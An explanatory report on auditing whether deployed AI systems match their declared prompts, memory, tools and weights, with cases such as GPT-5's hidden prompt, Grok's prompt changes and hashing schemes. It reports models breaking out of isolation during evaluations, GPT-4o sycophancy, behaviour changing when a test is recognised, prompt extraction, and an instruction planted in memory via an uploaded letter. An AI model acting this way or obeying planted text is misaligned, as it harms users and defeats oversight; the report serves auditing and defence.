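# Verifying that evaluated AI systems match their declared prompts, memory and tools

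## How an AI system's answer depends on more than its model

Verifying the configuration of an AI system means checking that the system somebody tested, or that the public uses, has the prompts, memory, tools and settings that its developer or operator claims. This is needed because the trained model is only one part of a product built on a large language model, which is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Ordinary software around the model decides what text goes into it and what happens to the text that comes out. An engineer can edit that software in an afternoon, which may change the system's answers without any change to the model.

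The same model can score very differently depending on the software that runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects cases from tests of AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task by calling tools in a loop. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% inside the open-source coding program OpenCode and 12% inside a rival, Cursor. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because those scores represent one task solved against six and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. In another case, on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with software written for that benchmark and 6.7% with AutoGPT, a general-purpose program.

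From here on, *configuration* means everything besides the user's message that shapes an answer: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), prompts, memory, retrieval, tools, filters, settings, and the routing of requests to models or servers. An evaluation describes one configuration, and its result may not hold for another.

### How one request is assembled

Three parties usually contribute text to the model's input. The provider runs the model and sells access through an API, an interface to which other companies' software sends requests. The operator builds a product on top, and the user types into it. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own messages above those of the operator, which OpenAI calls "the developer", and the operator's above the user's. OpenAI may insert messages without the operator's knowledge,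 and users may not know that either company has added text before their question.

The operator's main contribution is the system prompt, which is any set of instructions that a developer, operator or provider places before the user's message. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. Such prompts set a persona, the permitted topics, the tone and the grounds for refusal, and companies rarely publish them. Lin and colleagues grant that companies have a fair reason for withholding them, since a published prompt helps attackers and gives away design work. But without seeing the prompt, a user cannot tell whether a chatbot has been instructed to deny being an AI, an instruction found in one prompt in their collection.

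An AI system's answer also depends on its tools, which are programs, such as a calculator or a web search, that the model can ask to use. The model's input includes a text definition of each tool. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide from the company whose software many people use to run open models, lists the contents of this definition as the function's name, its arguments and their types, and a description of its purpose. The software ignores the code inside the function. An operator could therefore replace the program behind a tool without changing its definition, and the model's input would stay the same until the tool returned a result.

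Providers may add their own text to the model's input. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the API automatically adds a system prompt to any request that offers tools. For Claude Opus 5.5 in the default setting, this prompt takes up 286 tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that language models read and providers count for billing. The operator does not write this added prompt, but Anthropic publishes its token count.

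The model may also read stored memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions, and passages retrieved from a document store or the web. Retrieval lets an assistant answer from last week's version of a rulebook, for instance.

A chat template joins all of this into one sequence. Programmers work with lists of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "system", but Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model, like any other language model of this type, only continues a sequence of tokens. The template puts the messages in order and adds special markers to show where the user's words begin and where the answer should start. Two models built from the same base can need different markers, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do, and either would perform much worse with the wrong ones.

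A template can also add words to the input. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the exact template for each of the two model families it evaluates. For LLaDA-8B, the template adds only markers to the user's message. For Dream-7B, it also automatically inserts a system message containing the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." This sentence is probably harmless, and the paper reports it, but a reader who knew only the test questions would not know the full input.

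OpenAI's guide to the format of its gpt-oss models shows a complete request, only a small part of which comes from the user. It begins with a system message that names the model as ChatGPT and gives a knowledge cutoff, the current date, the level of reasoning effort and a list of output channels. The operator's message comes next, with an instruction to use a friendly tone and definitions of three functions, one for the user's location and two for the weather. The user's question about the weather in San Francisco follows, and the request ends with a marker that starts the model's turn.

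The model outputs a request to call a weather function, which it cannot run itself. Other software runs the function, appends the result (sunny, temperature 20) to everything that came before, and sends the longer sequence through the model again. The model can then write the answer.

In that example's format, the *developer* message contains what most people call the system prompt, and the *system* message contains something else, so an auditor who asks an operator for "the system message" could get the wrong text. The auditor would also find that the full input changes every midnight, even if no one edits it, because the system message includes the date.

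### Where memory comes from

Processing a request does not change the model's weights, and the model carries nothing over to the next request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default. The operator's software sends the full conversation history every time, and the model appears to remember because it processes the whole exchange again. Anthropic also lets operators write earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so an operator can add examples or commitments outside the system prompt that the model will treat as its own past words.

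Providers also offer to store the history for operators. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, but also describes an object that stores a conversation and supplies it again across sessions and devices. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, while stored conversations have no such limit. Anthropic has a shorter-lived version in beta, in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Even when the provider stores the history, the earlier text still goes back into the model. When an operator chains responses together, OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens again as input.

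*Persistent memory* is information that a system stores in one session and makes available to the model in a later one. Software may paste saved notes into the prompt before the user's first message, or the model may call a tool that opens a file. Anthropic's memory tool works in the second way, with files that the operator controls. The two methods leave different traces, since pasted notes lengthen the input from the start, while a file's contents are added only when the model calls the tool. Either way, a claim that an assistant "has no memory" is about the software and files around the model, so nobody can check it by examining the model's weights.

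Text can also drop out of the input. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request. OpenAI's Model Spec provides for cutting the history of a ChatGPT conversation that exceeds this limit, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know that text has been cut, or which parts remain.

### Declared, evaluated and served configurations

Because many parties add text to the model's input, it helps to distinguish three configurations. The *declared configuration* is the one the developer or operator says it evaluated or is using. The *evaluated configuration* is the one that ran during the evaluation. The *served configuration* is the one that answers users at a given time and place.

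A system can stop matching its declared description without anyone acting in bad faith. Gertler and colleagues point out that a description written at release becomes outdated when somebody later changes the list of tools or the permissions. They propose recording five things instead of one: what ships, which parts may change, what is in place when a run begins, what changes materially during the run, and what is in place when it ends. As an illustration, they fill in these records for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from its public documentation. The release entries are easy enough to complete, but for the state at the start of a run they could only note that the product does not produce such a record by itself.

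Sometimes the evaluated and served configurations differ on purpose. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations that ran without the safeguards of its deployed products, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into third-party systems. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's later, preliminary experiments with a new evaluation, in which the measured tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under the production software and system prompt. The figure comes from the developer and applies only to that evaluation. Still, with a gap that large, a result from either setup would be badly wrong for the other.

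A company may also serve more than one configuration at a time. OpenAI's Model Spec allows the company to vary its system-level rules by product and by user characteristics such as age, so two people who ask the same question at the same moment may be using different systems.

### What an auditor can see

Writers on auditing usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they use grey-box in different ways. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses it for a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as its activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the deployment around the model, including logs, the prompts in use, retrieval stores and records of tool calls, but not the weights. The second sense is far more useful for checking a configuration, because someone who has only the weights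 cannot tell what prompt an operator uses with them. This report instead uses four plainer levels of access.

An auditor with *outputs only* sends messages and studies the replies, as any customer could. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and requires little technical skill. The paper's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" is too strong, because the replies reflect only the configuration that answered the auditor, on that account and on that day, and an operator could serve the public a different one.

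*Outputs with provider metadata* add the fields that an API returns with the text, such as the model's name, the reason the answer stopped and the number of input tokens. In Anthropic's documentation, the two-word request "Hello, Claude" returns a count of 12 input tokens. An auditor can compare such a count with the text she knows about. But the metadata goes to whoever sent the API request. For a finished product, that is normally the operator, so she needs the operator to pass it on.

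*Operator logs* can contain the prompts, retrieved passages and tool calls themselves, provided that the operator recorded them and hands over the genuine records. Even an honest and complete log covers only what the operator sent, so it will not include a message that the provider inserted afterwards.

*On-site inspection* lets the auditor examine the machines, files and code that serve users, at the operator's site and, where possible, the provider's. She no longer has to rely on someone else's description of the system, but her findings still depend on when she visits and whether she can link the files she inspects to the process that answers users.

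### A running example

The following case is fictional and will return throughout. A benefits-advice assistant answers questions from the public about welfare payments. An evaluation has found its advice acceptable, and its operator declares this configuration:

| Component | Declared |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 412 tokens |
| Definitions of two tools | 230 tokens |
| Template overhead (markers and fixed text) | 12 tokens |
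| Persistent memory | none |
| Web access | none |

If the declaration is correct, the model's context contains 654 tokens before a claimant types anything, and nothing from an earlier conversation or a website can affect the advice. When a claimant asks whether he can keep his housing support if he takes a part-time job, the answer should depend on his message, the declared text, the model and its settings, and what the two tools return.

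The auditor has the evaluation's results and this table. She has to find out whether the system that ran matched the table, both during the evaluation and when the man with the part-time job asked his question.

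## What counts as an undeclared component

A part of the running configuration is an *undeclared component* if removing it would change the system's outputs on some input within the evaluation's scope (the *removal test*) and a reader of the declaration could not know it was there (the *reader test*).

Suppose the operator of the benefits-advice assistant added "Keep answers under 100 words" to the system prompt after the evaluation, but its table still lists 412 tokens. The instruction shortens some answers, and a longer one might have told the man with the part-time job about an exception that the short one left out. Nobody could learn of the instruction from the table, so it is an undeclared component, even if the operator only wanted to help people who read on their phones.

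### Applying the two tests

A language model usually picks each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, so the same question can get two different answers when nothing has changed. The removal test therefore compares probabilities. Write P(y | x, s) for the probability that configuration s returns the answer y to the message x, and s − k for the same configuration without component k. The component passes if

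P(y | x, s) ≠ P(y | x, s − k)

for at least one answer y and one message x in scope. Nobody can remove a setting such as the degree of randomness, so for settings the comparison is with the declared value, or with the usual default if the declaration gives none.

This is a low threshold, since almost any text added to the input will shift some probability a little. It is safer to count a component first and measure its effect afterwards. A higher threshold would spare operators from listing trivial things, but they would have to judge the size of an effect before anyone else knew about the component, and an operator who thought an addition harmless would leave it out. A *material difference*, meaning one large enough to change the conclusion drawn from an evaluation, is a stricter standard that many undeclared components will not meet.

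Removing one component at a time can also miss a component's effect. If the provider and the operator both instruct the model to refuse medical questions, deleting only one of the instructions may not change the model's behavior, and only deleting both would show their effect.

The reader test requires that readers know a component is present, but its wording can stay private. Anthropic's automatic system prompt for tool use is declared in this sense, because operators can learn from the documentation that it exists. Reserving a general right to add components is not enough. OpenAI's Model Spec allows the company to insert its own messages, but an operator who reads it still cannot tell whether OpenAI has inserted one into her product. A replacement can also fail the reader test. If the benefits operator swapped its prompt for a different one of exactly 412 tokens, the table would look correct,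 and no reader could know that the evaluated text had been replaced.

### The hidden prompt in GPT-5's API

In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (15 August 2025), the programmer Simon Willison reported sending GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt, and getting back "2025-08-15". GPT-5 could not have learned that day's date in training, so something must have supplied the date along with his request. When he repeated the question with his own system prompt, "speak french", GPT-5 answered in French and again gave the correct date, so his prompt had not replaced whatever was already there.

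Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to output what seemed to be the whole text. It contained the date, a statement that the model was an assistant accessed through an API, a list of output channels, the unexplained line "Juice: 64", and a setting called "oververbosity". The setting was 3 on a scale from 1 (the bare minimum) to 10 (as much detail as possible), and the model was to treat it as a default that operators and users could override.

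Willison could not confirm this text, but he thought it was accurate because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. He also asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity, and it answered "about 3/10". This is weaker support than it seems, because his question supplied the unusual term and a model that writes concisely might well give a low number. The date line is almost certainly genuine, and the rest probably is too.

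If the verbosity setting was real, it easily passes the removal test, because it would have shortened answers whenever an operator had not specified a length. On the reader test, Willison knew of no official documentation and asked OpenAI to provide some, adding that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it. A researcher who evaluated GPT-5 through the API that month and reported "no system prompt" would have made a false declaration in good faith.

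### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* gives the example of a question about why enterprise software is hard to replace. In a statement reproduced in the article, xAI said that somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person or release the text of the change.

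It was the second such explanation in a few months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

The May case shows why the removal test should not be too narrow in scope. An instruction about one political topic changed replies about business software. If the operator of a software helpdesk built on Grok had found such an instruction, they might have left it off the declaration because it seemed irrelevant to customers' questions.

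In the same statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to let the public review every change. Its GitHub page now lists a public collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot on X. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of companies' disclosures by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that by November 2025 the collection also included the prefix prompts that xAI injects into API requests to Grok models. Willison wanted OpenAI to document this kind of text. According to the comparison, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta provide no transparency about the system prompts of their leading systems. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its web interface and mobile apps, but these do not apply to its API and, as Willison had reported, omit the tool descriptions.

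Publication did not prevent a worse incident two months later, when the Grok bot posted antisemitic material on X on 8 July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the team's explanation that an update to an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. the night before had altered the bot's behaviour. According to the full statement, copied on the website *Groks instructies*, the update caused the software to append old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use, and it was active for 16 hours. The underlying language model had not changed. xAI also said that it usually evaluates the model alone and then tests the complete bot with its system prompt and tools. On that account, the served bot included old instructions that were absent from the configuration xAI had evaluated.

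xAI then ran a removal test. The statement, part of which Willison (2025) quoted on 12 July, describes "multiple ablations", experiments in which engineers take out parts of a system and look for a change in its behaviour. They traced the trouble to three lines. One told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two look harmless: match the tone and context of the post, and reply like a human in an engaging way. xAI's explanation was that these lines led the bot to go along with whatever the earlier posts in a thread contained, including hate speech. The statement gives no figures, and it leaves open whether any one line would have been enough alone. Still, a reviewer who had only read the two harmless lines would probably have passed them.

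The appended text also fails the reader test, and this time there was a published declaration to compare it with. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. He blamed xAI's manual process for updating the collection and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when the company deploys it. That would help with edits to the prompt file, but it might not have caught the July text, which other code added at a later step.

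Short instructions can also have smaller, steadier effects. The New York Times asked Grok the same questions as its prompt changed over several months. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, by 11 July 2025 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly through simple additions such as an instruction to be politically incorrect. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

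### GPT-4o and changed weights

In April 2025 ChatGPT became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. From outside, this could have looked like Grok's trouble with instructions, but the main cause was a change in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each major update to GPT-4o involves new post-training, the stage in which the developer adjusts a model's weights to favour some kinds of answer over others. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

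Memory had a limited part in this. OpenAI lists better use of memory, alongside user feedback and fresher data, among the update's intended improvements. Its early assessment was that these changes may each have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. OpenAI also says that a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that memory increased it broadly. A test on a fresh account could therefore have understated the problem for some users.

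The new GPT-4o weights were not an undeclared component, because they were the model itself and not a separate part that could be removed. The remedy was to restore the old weights. A reader who saw "GPT-4o" on a declaration knew that the model had weights but could not know that OpenAI had replaced them, because the company expected the update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it.

However, OpenAI's response to the problem did add a component. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. Within a week, "GPT-4o" could have meant the old weights, the new weights with the usual prompt, or the new weights with an emergency prompt. A researcher who measured sycophancy on the Monday morning might have attributed an improvement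 to the model when it came from the prompt.

### Substitution, routine change and test recognition

In *model substitution*, a service runs a different model from the one it names, such as a smaller and cheaper one. Auditors then need to identify the weights, and researchers have built statistical tests for this. A service can also add an undeclared component while running the model it names, so proving that the model is genuine would not rule one out.

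Routine changes to a system that keeps its name include new weights, as with GPT-4o, and edits to prompts, filters or server software. Such a change may add an undeclared component, remove a declared one, or do neither. A component can also be undeclared without any change, if it was present from the start and nobody listed it.

A model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. xAI (2025), in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, warns that a system may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it can recognise an evaluation environment. The prompts, memory, tools and weights can then be identical during and after the evaluation. The difference comes from the messages, perhaps because test questions are tidier than real ones. An auditor could confirm every line of the declared configuration and still be misled by the evaluation. She would need more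 realistic tests rather than a better declaration.

### Stable names and bound claims

These cases all raise the question of what a name such as "GPT-4o" refers to. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Ristea and Mavroudis compare hosted AI systems with ordinary software. An audit of ordinary software can refer to one exact file, and anyone can later check whether they have the same file. The public name of a hosted AI system points to a service that assembles its configuration anew for each request.

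They define a *resolution* as a mapping r from a set of identifiers I to a set of configurations S, with an extra value ⊥ for identifiers that lead to no configuration:

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

The configuration that a name i reaches can depend on circumstances such as the time, the user, the region, the account type or the route a request takes. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that i reaches under a set of circumstances c. The resolution has *referential stability* for i over a context C, a range of such circumstances, if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. It is unstable if i reaches more than one materially different configuration within C.

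Stability is therefore always relative to a range. If the benefits operator makes a material edit to its prompt on 10 March and changes nothing else that month, the assistant's name is stable from 1 to 9 March but unstable over March as a whole. Similarly, a name can be stable for users in one country but unstable for users worldwide.

A claim about a system is *bound* in a context if the name it uses is stable there and leads to some configuration, and *unbound* otherwise. Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim such as "this assistant gives accurate advice" into two assertions. The substantive one is that somebody evaluated a configuration and found its advice accurate. The referential one is that other people who use the assistant in the given context reach that same configuration. An unbound claim may be true of the system somebody tested, but a later reader has no procedure for identifying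 that system from the name. If a second team tries to replicate the result and gets a different one, it cannot tell whether the first team was wrong, the methods differed or the system had changed.

The two authors tried the most detailed identifier they could find, a code OpenAI attached to API responses, but it varied too much to serve as a stable reference even for dated model versions.

A bound claim can still concern a system with undeclared components. If OpenAI had sent the same verbosity instruction with every request to GPT-5 for a year, a claim about the length of GPT-5's answers would have been bound in that respect, because every user got the same instruction. But users could not have known why the answers were short. Conversely, an operator that edits its prompt every day and publishes each edit hides nothing, but last month's evaluation no longer describes the current product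 of the same name. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the declaration is complete and whether the name still refers to the same system.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe two ways in which a system can differ from what its name suggests. This is usually unintentional. Providers update weights, prompts and filters as maintenance, test versions on some users, apply different policies to different accounts and adapt to local law. Another company may host a modified copy of a model under the original name.

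In the adversarial case, which Ristea and Mavroudis call a concealed update, a provider changes the configuration and tunes the new one to give the old answers to questions that an auditor is likely to ask. The provider would need to know the auditor's methods or infer them from public benchmarks and logs of her requests. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the auditor could not detect the change even with unlimited queries. That seems too strong as a general claim, because it holds only for questions that the provider anticipated, and they themselves recommend keeping some questions secret and replacing them over time.

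They distinguish a concealed update from substitution because the provider still classifies the new configuration as the same system. This distinction is of little use to an auditor, since it depends on how the provider describes its own conduct. It is more useful for her to distinguish changes in the weights from changes in the text and software around them, because she would look for them in different places. The definition of an undeclared component doesn't depend on intent either. xAI's old instructions came back by accident and somebody inserted the May instruction on purpose, but both meet the same two conditions.

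### Hard cases

**A date line that the provider adds** is an undeclared component unless the provider documents it or the operator lists it. A benefits assistant needs the date to work out which year's rates apply and whether a claimant can still appeal, so removing the line would change answers in scope. The declaration can't give the line's exact text, because the date changes every day, but it can state the rule that the provider inserts today's date. Once the rule is declared, a new date is not a hidden change, just as a new question from a user is not. Under Ristea and Mavroudis's definition, the change of date makes the name unstable only where the difference is material.

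An open model's chat template may contain a default system prompt. Developers usually release the template with the weights, and anyone can read it. A declaration that identifies the exact template, such as Dream-7B's, therefore covers the default prompt without repeating its words. If the declaration gives only the model's name and "system prompt: none", the default prompt is undeclared. When the model is hosted, the host can also choose a different prompt. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison makes this point about DeepSeek and Meta, whose weights are public, and adds that neither company disclosed the prompt on its own hosted service. Reading the public template would not show which prompts those services used.

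A filter outside the model is an undeclared component if nobody mentions it. It may leave the model's input and weights untouched, but the user sees the output of the whole configuration. xAI's framework declares, at least in outline, filters that check conversations for narrow topics connected with biological and chemical weapons. When these filters activate, they return a brief refusal where the user might otherwise have received an answer.

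In the same framework, xAI reserves the right to answer restricted requests from vetted users, including trusted third-party safety auditors. This is reasonable, since an auditor may need to measure what the model can do without its safeguards. But an auditor who did not know her account was exempt would wrongly report that the public could get answers that the filter blocks.

A trial version shown to only some users can contain an undeclared component. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users before launch, and xAI (2026) says in the June 2026 edition of its framework that features may differ between consumers and businesses. Suppose the benefits operator gives 5% of claimants a version with an extra instruction to recommend the online form. For those claimants, the instruction is an undeclared component, even though the declaration is accurate for the other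 95%. A note that "some users may see trial versions" would not be enough to declare the instruction, because it does not specify what the trial adds.

Trials are also easy to miss. If the operator assigns versions by account and 5% of accounts are in the trial, an auditor with one account has a 95% chance of never seeing the trial version, however many questions she asks. With 60 randomly assigned accounts, the chance that none is in the trial falls to about 5% (0.95^60), but she would still have to notice that a few accounts were giving different answers.

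Whether a prompt disclosed to the auditor but not to the public counts as undeclared depends on who reads the declaration. The EU's AI Code of Practice, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's November edition, commits signatories to provide the system prompt in a Model Report. The prompt is then declared to readers of that report, but undeclared to a member of the public who has only a product page that doesn't mention it. A company with good reasons for secrecy can easily fix this by stating publicly that it has a confidential system prompt and that an auditor has read it. The public then knows the prompt exists but must trust the auditor about its contents.

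**A third party can plant text in memory.** For example, a claimant might upload a letter from his landlord containing an instruction for the assistant to remember that the claimant is not entitled to housing support. The assistant saves this as a note, which affects its advice the following week. In the running example, the operator has declared no memory, so both the planted note and the memory that holds it are clearly undeclared.

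If the operator had declared persistent memory, the verdict would depend on its declared rules for what goes in. An operator can't list every note in advance, any more than it can list every web page a search tool might return, but it can declare the store and who may write to it. A note from the landlord would be undeclared if the operator had described the memory as the claimant's own statements, but declared if the operator had warned that the assistant saves text from uploaded documents without review. Whether the operator knew about the note would not change the verdict, although it may matter a good deal for blame.

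Ordinary input that a system is supposed to read does not count as an undeclared component. In July 2025, hateful posts on X influenced Grok's replies, but the bot was supposed to read the thread. The undeclared component was the set of old instructions that made it follow the posts' tone.

**A habit trained into the weights** is not an undeclared component, provided that the declaration identifies the weights correctly. For example, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said. xAI explained, in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July, that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that as xAI's product it should align itself with the company. xAI added a line to its published prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for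 Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company also promised "a fix to the underlying model", which implies that it believed the habit was in the weights.

Engineers can counteract such a habit with a prompt or train it away, but they cannot remove it without changing the model itself. Evaluations are meant to find habits, and no declaration could list all of a model's tendencies. From outside, though, the habit looked much like the effect of a secret instruction to consult Musk. The published prompt could not rule out such an instruction, because it had omitted the lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts a week earlier.

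## Digests and signed hardware reports

People can check whether a system's prompt and weights match the declared ones by comparing digests. A *digest* is a short, fixed-length value that a *hash function* computes from a file. The same file always gives the same digest, and in practice a different file gives a different one. An auditor could also check a prompt by reading the declared version next to the text in use, but many people who rely on a declaration may not see the prompt, and nobody can compare gigabytes of weights by eye.

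SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is a one-line prompt or a model's weights. Changing one character of the input flips each bit of the digest with a probability of about one half. If somebody changed "under 100 words" to "under 900 words" in the benefits assistant's prompt, about 128 of the 256 bits would change. The new digest would look unrelated to the old one, so an auditor would know that the prompt had changed but not where or by how much.

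There are more possible files than digests, so some files must have the same digest. SHA-256 counts as a *cryptographic* hash function because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest, or to recover a file from its digest except by guessing files and hashing each guess.

This closes a gap in the benefits operator's table, since a different prompt of exactly 412 tokens would have a different digest.

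Git, which stores successive versions of software, identifies each version by a digest, or hash, of its contents. Ristea and Mavroudis give this as an example of a reference that is stable by construction. A hosted AI system has no single file to hash, so the auditor and the operator first have to agree on a *configuration manifest*, a list of the configuration's parts.

### Hashing a configuration step by step

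A manifest for the benefits assistant might have these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| model | Name of the model and digest of its weights |
| chat_template | Exact text of the template |
| system_prompt | Exact text, 412 tokens |
| tools | Two definitions and a digest of the program behind each |
| settings | Degree of randomness and maximum length of an answer |
| filters | Name and version of each filter |
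| persistent_memory | "none" |
| web_access | "none" |

Writing the list is useful in itself because the operator's original declaration left out the model, the settings and the filters. Some fields may be weaker evidence than they look. An operator that rents its model from a provider can't hash the weights, so it can enter only a name. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the weights behind "GPT-4o" without changing the name.

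Next, software writes each field in a fixed format. Call the formatted version of field i c(fᵢ), and the hash function H. The software hashes each field separately:

dᵢ = H(c(fᵢ))

It then puts the names n and digests d of all k fields into an agreed order and hashes that list:

D = H(c([(n₁, d₁), …, (nₖ, dₖ)]))

D is a digest of the whole manifest. The operator publishes it with the declaration. The auditor later collects the same fields from the running system and computes their digest. If the result is D, every listed field matches the declaration character for character.

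If she gets a different value, she compares the digests of the individual fields. If only the system_prompt digest has changed, she can ask for the old and new prompts without examining the weights or tools. If the operator had published only D, she would know that something had changed but would have to search every field to find it. She should run this check at least twice, once for the system that ran during the evaluation and once for the system that answers claimants.

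### False alarms and false matches

Hash functions work on characters and ignore meaning. These two lines are in JSON, a common text format for labelled data, and both describe an assistant with no memory and no web access:

```
{"web_access": "none", "persistent_memory": "none"}
{"persistent_memory":"none","web_access":"none"}
```

The two lines order and space their labels differently, so their digests differ. A routine software update could easily rewrite the file in this way and cause a false alarm. *Canonical formatting* prevents this by allowing only one way to write the same data. It sorts the labels alphabetically and removes the spaces between items, which turns the first line into the second.

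Canonical formatting should sort labels but not change quoted text, such as prompts, or reorder lists. Every space and line break in a system prompt is part of the model's input, so an extra blank line changes the tokens. The order of the tool definitions may also matter, since the chat template usually copies them into the input in the order given.

Some false alarms will remain because text that looks the same can produce different digests. Windows and Linux mark the end of a line differently, and a computer can store "é" as one character or as two. A date line also changes the prompt's digest whenever the date changes, so the operator should hash the prompt with an empty slot for the date and declare the rule that fills the slot. Persistent memory changes too often for one fixed digest and needs its own method.

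The opposite mistake, a false match, happens when formatting removes a real difference. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes one in a governance program for AI agents. The program's log converted any value that JSON couldn't represent to plain text before hashing it. A date object and the same date stored as text therefore had the same digest, so an attacker could swap them unnoticed. The fix, about 15 lines of code, adds the type of each such value before hashing.

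### Confirming a prompt without publishing it

Anyone can test a guess at a prompt against its digest, although the digest doesn't reveal the prompt directly. If an operator's whole prompt is "You are a helpful assistant.", an outsider will probably guess it on the first try. A long prompt is also at risk if most of it has leaked. Suppose someone has an old copy of the benefits prompt and suspects the operator has since inserted a savings limit below £100,000. An ordinary computer can hash all 100,000 versions within seconds and find the one that matches.

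A secret random value, called a *salt*, prevents this. The operator draws a random string r of 256 bits, puts it in front of the prompt p, and publishes

C = H(r ‖ p)

where ‖ means joining the two. An outsider who guesses the prompt correctly still can't confirm it, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of r to try. The operator gives r and p to the auditor in private, and she recomputes C. The operator also can't swap in a harmless prompt when the auditor arrives, because it would need another pair of values with the same digest. Cryptographers call C a *commitment*, since it fixes the text without showing it.

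The auditor can now report that the prompt behind C contains nothing objectionable. The public still has to trust her reading, but a second auditor can confirm that he has the same text.

Each field needs its own salt, because anyone who learned a salt shared by all fields could start guessing what the other fields contain. The operator should also keep a field's salt for as long as its text stays the same, since a new salt alone changes the digest.

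Someone also has to keep the prompt, because nobody can recover its text from a digest. Gertler and colleagues would let prompts stay private, but they require the operator to retain the files behind any hashes so that an authorised person can retrieve them. If the operator deletes a prompt, the digest can still confirm a copy found elsewhere.

### What current schemes put on the list

KYA (Know Your Agents), the program in which Quadri found the date problem, computes a SHA-256 digest of an agent's definition in canonical JSON and keeps a copy of each approved version. When a later digest differs, KYA lists the fields that changed from the approved version. The operator can also sign the digest with a private key, and an auditor can use the matching public key to verify who approved the definition.

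Quadri says the digest covers 18 fields, but the printed list has 19 names. The list includes the system prompt, model, permitted and denied tools, access level, human oversight, and the other agents the agent may delegate work to. KYA leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details so that the digest stays the same from run to run. The list has no separate entry for persistent memory, the chat template or the degree of randomness, all of which would belong in the benefits assistant's manifest.

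Quadri names three kinds of change that the digest does not catch. The provider may change the model behind the same name, a tool may return different data, or somebody may alter the documents the agent retrieves text from. All three could affect the advice a claimant receives. For instance, if the tool that supplies benefit rates began to return last year's figures, the assistant would give wrong answers even though the digest still matched.

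*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes a record that also includes the connections between the parts. Each prompt, tool, model or policy becomes an item with its own digest, and any edit creates a new revision and leaves the old one intact. A *release baseline* lists the exact revisions that make up one version of the whole system. Because the record shows which items depend on which, software can work out what a change might affect.

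This could help an auditor decide what to test again. In a test system with 11 items, a change to the model affected five of them, while smaller changes affected two. In another, with 13 items, checking only direct connections found six of the nine affected items, and following indirect connections found the other three. Quessadda-Vial ran nine such cases five times each, three cases for each of three popular agent frameworks, and got identical results. This is reassuring about the software, though a fixed calculation on a small diagram should give the same answer every time.

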